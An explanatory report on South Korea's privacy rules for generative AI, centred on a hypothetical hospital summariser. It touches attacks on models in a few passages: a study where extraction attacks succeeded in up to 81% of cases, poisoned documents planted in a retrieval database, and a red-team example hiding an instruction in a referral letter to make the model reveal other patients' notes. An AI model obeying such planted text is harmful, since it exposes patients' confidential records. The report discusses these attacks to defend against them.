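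Researchers at Asan Medical Center, a large hospital in Seoul, tested this risk by training a language model on the medical records of 26,434 patients from 2017 to 2021 and then attacking it. The attacks succeeded in up to 81% of cases.

That figure is the maximum rate of successful attacks, not the share of patients whose records came out. It also doesn't show how often a model would leak data during ordinary use by doctors. Even so, it is a poor result for anyone hoping to train on raw notes and rely on the model to keep them secret. It supports the PIPC's advice to use several levels of protection. Removing identifiers before training is particularly important, because an attacker can't extract a card number that wasn't in the training data. The test doesn't show how much each of the PIPC's recommended measures would have lowered the rate.

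Privacy-preserving training tries to limit what the model memorises in the first place. KLRI list privacy-enhancing technologies among the guide's recommendations, and the best-known is differential privacy. During training, the developer caps how much any one record can change the model and adds random noise. In its basic form, the guarantee is

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\leq e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

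Here $D$ and $D'$ are two datasets that differ only in one patient's records, $M$ is the training process and $S$ is any set of possible results. A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) gives stronger protection. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, including a patient's records can make any result at most about 11% more likely. When $\varepsilon$ is 3, including them can make a result up to about 20 times as likely. The hospital would have to apply the guarantee to each patient rather than each note, because one person may have hundreds of notes.

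The noise tends to obscure rare cases, which most easily identify a patient but are also where a doctor might most need an accurate summary. Another option is to train the summariser on synthetic notes. This avoids training it directly on real records, though the program that generates the notes may itself have memorised some of those records.

Correcting or deleting what a model has learned about one person can require retraining the whole model, at great expense, according to 장재영, a researcher at the Korea Internet & Security Agency. Machine unlearning is meant to remove selected information without starting again, but in early 2025 장재영 described it as still under research and recommended filtering and fine-tuning in the meantime. Both can suppress an answer while leaving the underlying information in the model. According to GRC Report, the PIPC's guide discusses unlearning and also knowledge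 distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Distillation complicates removal because the second model may have picked up personal data from the first.

### Securing the system around the model

At the system level, access control determines who can use the model and what the model can access. PIPA requires access control for any system that processes personal data. In the hospital, a doctor should be able to summarise the notes of patients in their care, while a billing clerk may need only dates and treatment codes. The same limits have to apply to other programs that connect to the model, or a clerk could get around them through a scheduling app.

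Input filters check what users send to the model, and output filters check its answers. KLRI mentions automatically detecting and blocking personal data in both. Blocking every patient's name might work for a general chatbot, but a discharge summary has to contain the patient's own details, so the hospital's output filter should instead look for information about anyone else. Filters reliably catch a number in a known format but can easily miss a sentence that identifies a patient's sister without naming her.

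With RAG, the hospital can correct or delete a note in the database without retraining the model, but the database becomes another source of leaks. The system should check a doctor's permissions before it retrieves a note, because once the note reaches the model, only the output filter can stop an unauthorized doctor from seeing it. The hospital also needs to control who can add documents, since a planted one could corrupt the summaries.

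For public institutions, the PIPC has since linked the strength of these safeguards to the task. Its guidelines of 23 July 2026 class summarisation as a simple task that needs baseline measures, including clear lists of permitted and prohibited uses, and input and output filters (PIPC, 2026). They advise stricter access controls where an institution connects databases to analyse information and make recommendations. A public hospital's summariser only partly fits the simple category because its data are highly sensitive. Since the PIPC tells institutions to consider context as well as category, the hospital should treat the baseline as a minimum and add the stricter access controls if it connects the summariser to its full patient database.

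## Deployment, individuals' rights and internal governance

### Testing, permitted uses and complaints

Safeguards that work separately can fail when an organisation combines them. According to the Korean version of Shin & Kim's summary, the PIPC therefore advises organisations to check a system's accuracy and stability in its actual operating environment, and to fix any privacy risks they find, before release.

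The hospital could test its summariser by loading records for invented patients into the live system and having a doctor, a nurse and a billing clerk each try to retrieve them. If the clerk gets a diagnosis, the hospital has found a leak without exposing a real patient. Fifty tidy notes on a developer's laptop would be a poor test because real notes are full of abbreviations, some patients share a name, and doctors forget to log out of shared computers. Baker McKenzie recommend keeping written records of tests for privacy risks, bias and accuracy.

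The organisation also publishes an acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may and may not do with the system. It can base much of the policy on the foreseeable misuses it wrote down when it set the purpose. The hospital might let doctors draft discharge letters but forbid staff to look up colleagues or neighbours. Shin & Kim add that the organisation should enforce the policy, which probably means logging use and suspending people who break the rules.

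After release, people need an easy way to report inappropriate or harmful answers. Some reports will start a legal deadline. Suppose a patient sends a hospital a screenshot of its website chatbot answering with another patient's test results. This confirms one leak and suggests there may be others. Since 11 September 2026, an organisation in this position has had 72 hours from becoming aware of the problem to warn other people whose data may also have leaked, as Financial News' *Severe Fine of 10% of Total Revenue for Leaks* (2026) explains. Leaving the screenshot unread in a general inbox over a long weekend would use up most of that time.

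### Access, correction and automated decisions

PIPA lets people see the data a controller holds about them and require the controller to correct errors, delete data or suspend processing. The controller normally has ten days to respond. A patient could ask the hospital for the summaries as well as the original notes, and have an invented allergy removed from the summary and any system that copied it. The patient could also ask the hospital to stop using the notes for fine-tuning while continuing their treatment.

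These rights have limits. Korean medical law requires hospitals to keep treatment records for ten years, so a patient can't have the record itself deleted during that time. But that duty doesn't justify keeping another copy in a training file. PIPA limits the rights more broadly by exempting pseudonymised data from all four when a controller processes it for purposes such as scientific research. A hospital that trains on properly pseudonymised notes under Article 28-2 therefore doesn't have to find and remove one patient's notes from the file on request.

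PIPA has separate rules for decisions made by fully automated systems, including AI. Under Article 37-2, a person can refuse such a decision if it significantly affects their rights or duties, and can ask for an explanation or a review. The summariser wouldn't normally trigger these rules, because a doctor reads each summary and decides what to do. They would apply if the hospital used a language model to reject applicants for nursing jobs without anyone reading their applications.

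The right to refuse does not apply if the controller based the decision on consent, a contract or a statutory requirement. If the applicants had consented to automated screening, they could still ask for an explanation or a review but couldn't insist that the hospital set the result aside. Explaining the result would also be difficult, because a language model can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with why the applicant was rejected. The hospital would do better to disclose the criteria it set and have a person reassess the application.

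### Deleting data from a trained model

A hospital can be reasonably sure that a note deleted from a database is gone, but deleting the same note from a training file after training does not change the model. No particular weight contains the patient's name, so the hospital cannot remove the name by deleting a weight. Few organisations will pay to retrain a large model for one deletion request.

Jang (2024), in *Considerations for the Improving Domestic Personal Information Protection Act*, found that existing models of the personal data life cycle only partly fit AI training. Jang proposed a new cycle that runs from collection through training, retention, and generation and inference to a final stage of blocking, retraining and deletion. This at least gives a controller steps to take when it can't delete the data immediately.

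The PIPC's guide appears to accept a similar compromise. According to Baker McKenzie, a developer that relies on legitimate interests should give people feasible ways to exercise their rights and tell them clearly about any technical limits. If a patient asked the hospital to remove a note, it could delete the note from the training file and the RAG database, block related answers with a filter and leave the note out the next time it trained the model. It would also tell the patient that the current model might still contain traces of it.

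This compromise is sensible, but it doesn't fit the Act very well. Article 36 requires a controller to make deleted data unrecoverable and has no express exception for technical difficulty. The compromise is easier to defend if the weights don't count as personal data, but that is difficult to decide when a model can sometimes reproduce a patient's notes. A court could take a stricter view than the PIPC.

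The PIPC has been much stricter when a company built a model on unlawfully obtained data. In January 2025 it ruled on Kakao Pay, a mobile wallet that had sent 40 million users' data to Alipay. Alipay used the data to build customer scores for Apple Pay without notice or consent. IAPP reports that the PIPC imposed fines of 8.3 billion won and ordered Alipay to erase the algorithm. A company loses less by destroying a scoring model than by destroying a large language model, so the case doesn't show that the PIPC would readily order a large language model destroyed. But a developer with an unlawful dataset can't count on being allowed to keep the model and filter its answers.

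The IAPP advises developers to document which data went into each model and on what lawful basis, so that engineers can trace and remove particular records. Without this documentation, a hospital might not know which of its models were trained on a patient's note, or whether it had left the note out of the next model.

### Privacy policies

People can only exercise these rights if they know what an organisation does with their data. Since 2024 the PIPC has evaluated the privacy policies of selected services, including ones that use new technology or process large amounts of personal data. The average score across seven sectors rose from 57.9 in 2024 to 71 in 2025, according to DigitalToday, a Korean technology news site. Between the two evaluations, the PIPC explained its criteria through a manual, briefings and meetings with companies. Some of the increase may therefore come from companies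 learning what the evaluators wanted, and the two averages don't necessarily cover the same services.

The privacy policies of generative AI services were relatively weak in content, readability and accessibility. Some described the data they processed in broad terms, gave no legal basis or were vague about how long they kept data. Others said they shared data with "partners" without naming them. Some explained people's rights only in English, and a few mobile apps made users log in before they could read the policy. Long passages that read like translations also made the policies harder to follow. At a meeting with the PIPC, companies blamed the complexity of the technology and the difficulty of coordinating with their global headquarters, but agreed that they needed to explain themselves better.

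The PIPC revised its guidelines for writing privacy policies on 24 April 2026 and added an appendix on generative AI. Under the appendix, a service's privacy policy should state the AI's intended use and list any user inputs, including voice recordings and attachments, and any AI answers that the service collects or stores. The policy should say whether the service trains on users' data, how to opt out and how to report or challenge an inappropriate answer, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Privacy Policies to Become Simpler and More Specific in Response to AI*. It should also warn users about entering sensitive data or identification numbers. The PIPC went through the appendix with practitioners at a briefing on 28 April, DigitalToday reported.

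Most of these changes address the weaknesses found in the evaluations, but one could make policies less specific. A company with many recipients, or with recipients that often change, may now group them by type, such as "delivery workers", but must give people a way to find out who the actual recipients are. GRC Report's *South Korea Reworks Privacy Policy Rules* adds that companies can announce low-risk changes, such as a new list of subcontractors, together within a set period such as four weeks, which spares users frequent trivial notices. But if a chatbot sends prompts to several model providers, a new provider could matter a good deal to someone who has typed in a diagnosis, and the company would have to judge whether the change was low-risk.

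### Advice for users

In May 2026 the PIPC published a guide for people who use generative AI services. The PIPC chose eight issues from public complaints, policy proposals and common enquiries, and a subcommittee of the public-private policy council discussed them. The Asia Business Daily's *Government Publishes 'Personal Information Protection Guide' to Address Users' Questions* cites a Korea Press Foundation survey in which 89% of adults worried that generative AI would infringe their privacy.

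The guide explains whether services train on what people type, how to opt out, how to change the settings for saving or deleting chats, and what to do if an answer contains personal data. It also covers work documents and connections to outside services. MLex's *South Korean privacy regulator issues generative AI user-data guide* (2026) lists two further topics, how companies retain deleted chats and transfers of data abroad. Retention is important because a chat that disappears from the user's screen may remain on the company's servers for some time.

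Later that month the PIPC and CNIL, the French data protection authority, produced a one-page poster, *Generative AI & privacy* (2026), with similar advice. It tells users to compare services, limit the use of their data for training and use a temporary mode where they can.

All this helps people who have an account and some choice of service, but it does little for a patient whose doctor pastes notes into a chatbot, or for someone whose old blog post is already in a training set. Neither has any settings to change, so they depend on how the organisation manages its own systems.

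### The chief privacy officer's role

Baker McKenzie reports that the CPO should oversee a project from its inception until deployment. If the hospital consulted its CPO only for final approval, it might already have signed a contract that let the provider keep patients' notes.

Shin & Kim say that the CPO needs clear authority to supervise and direct the processing of personal data, and should work with the chief AI officer and the chief information security officer. If the summariser showed a doctor someone else's diagnosis, for example, the AI officer might adjust the model, the security officer might find a faulty permission, and the CPO would work out whom the hospital had to notify. The AI officer might want to launch when the CPO doesn't, so a hospital should decide in advance who can stop a release.

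The PIPC expects organisations to repeat their risk assessments and suggests red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. A red team at the hospital might pretend to be a doctor in an emergency, or hide an instruction in a referral letter telling the model to reveal other patients' notes. Repeating the same attacks after each update would make sense, because an attack that failed against the old version of the model may work against the new one.

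The PIPC recommends that organisations report serious weaknesses to their board or other highest decision-making body and promptly share the information with the relevant ministries, according to Asia Business Daily. The hospital's board could then pay for repairs or shut the summariser down, and the ministries could warn other hospitals that use the same model.

Some of this is now law. The amended PIPA makes the chief executive or business owner ultimately responsible for protecting personal data and requires them to provide enough staff and money. *PIPA Amendment Passes National Assembly Plenary Session*, a Chambers article by the law firm Lee & Ko, explains that the CPO's duties are also expanded to include budgets, staffing, and reporting to the chief executive and the board. Organisations above a certain size also need the board's approval to appoint, replace or dismiss a CPO, and must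 tell the PIPC. This should make it harder for a chief executive to remove a CPO who objects to a project.

방 (2026), in *700~800명 지정CPO들 '권한' 강화...CEO는 '책임' 강화*, reports an estimated 700 to 800 CPOs in organisations that must formally designate one. According to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in South Korea*, large tertiary hospitals are among the organisations whose CPO must have at least three years' experience in personal data protection and at least six in that and related fields combined. The PIPC is running a guidance period until the end of 2027, which may cover only the new rules on CPOs.

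### Three types of use in public bodies

The PIPC's guidelines of 23 July 2026 for public institutions adapt this approach to what an institution uses AI for. They set out ten points to check across design, development and operation, and advise different safeguards for three types of use. A local welfare office might have all three:

| Type of use | Example | What the PIPC advises |
|---|---|---|
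| Simple assistance | Summarising residents' complaints | Clear lists of permitted and prohibited uses; staff training; input and output filters |
| Analysis and recommendation | Linking databases to suggest benefits that a household has missed | A lawful basis for connecting outside databases; limits on inference and on use for other purposes; different access rights for different staff |
| Selection and decision-making | Choosing who receives a benefit | A close review of whether AI is necessary and effective; continuing checks on accuracy and representative data; procedures for objection, explanation and review |

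The office could use the same language model in all three cases, but the consequences of a mistake would differ. An employee can correct a bad summary by reading the complaint. If the office linked unpaid electricity bills to health records, it might infer that a resident was depressed, even though the resident never told anyone there. The PIPC advises institutions to apply purpose limits to such inferences as well as to the original data. In the third case, an error could leave a family without money for food.

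The rights over automated decisions in Article 37-2 do not cover fully automated administrative decisions under the General Act on Public Administration, which allows them only where a statute provides for them and the agency has no discretion. Someone who loses a benefit through such a decision may have to use the ordinary appeals process instead. An agency can avoid a fully automated decision by keeping an employee in the process, but this protects the claimant only if the employee has the time and authority to disagree with the system's output.

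The PIPC also tells institutions to connect their privacy and AI departments, centred on the CPO and chief AI officer, and to update their internal management plans. A help desk directs them to legal interpretation, a prior adequacy review or the sandbox, depending on the project. Smaller institutions may need the help desk most, since the PIPC acknowledges that some have too few AI and privacy experts to design detailed safeguards themselves.

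### How much force the guide has

The 2025 guide creates no penalties of its own, so the PIPC can only punish breaches of PIPA. The penalties for those breaches have become much heavier since it published the guide. Jung (2026), in *AmCham holds seminar on Korea's revised privacy law*, confirms that the amended Act took effect on 11 September 2026, giving chief executives and CPOs greater responsibilities and allowing fines of up to 10% of total revenue. The 10% maximum can apply to repeat violations and very large incidents only if they are deliberate or grossly negligent. According to Chambers, it can also apply, without that condition, to a data breach that happens because the controller failed to obey a corrective order. The calculation excludes revenue unrelated to the violation. In all other cases, the maximum remains 3%.

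Baker McKenzie's claim that following the guide gives companies an affirmative defence is at best partly right, because PIPA's exemption for controllers that took every required security measure covers only leaks. A company that trained a model without a lawful basis would still have broken the law, however good its filters were.

The guide is more useful for reducing a penalty. Controllers that invested in data protection beforehand can have the base amount cut by up to 40%. Financial News lists efforts beyond legal obligations among the criteria, and many of the guide's recommendations fit that description. The largest reduction would lower a base amount of 20 billion won to 12 billion before other adjustments. According to Chambers, deliberate or grossly negligent violations don't qualify for the reduction. The guide might still help indirectly, since records of testing and of the CPO's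 objections and approvals could persuade the PIPC that a failure wasn't grossly negligent.

The PIPC promised less than Baker McKenzie suggests. When it released the guide, its chairperson, Koh Haksoo, said he expected it to resolve legal uncertainties and help organisations build privacy into generative AI, but he didn't offer immunity to companies that followed it. When the PIPC does intend to spare companies a penalty, as in the prior adequacy review, it says so explicitly in the scheme's terms and examines the particular service first. Following the guide is therefore better described as "mitigating evidence" than as a "defence".

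The guide could also count against a company. Since August 2025 the PIPC has publicly advised developers to remove card numbers before training. A developer that left them in and then suffered a leak would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem. DLA Piper also notes that unlawfully giving personal data to a third party can lead to up to five years in prison, and that victims of some data breaches can claim up to five times their losses.

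A recommendation can also become binding on a particular company if the PIPC includes it in a corrective order. Suppose the PIPC ordered a retailer to put an output filter on its chatbot and the retailer didn't. If customers' data then leaked because there was no filter, the 10% maximum would apply, and the PIPC wouldn't have to show that the retailer had been grossly negligent.
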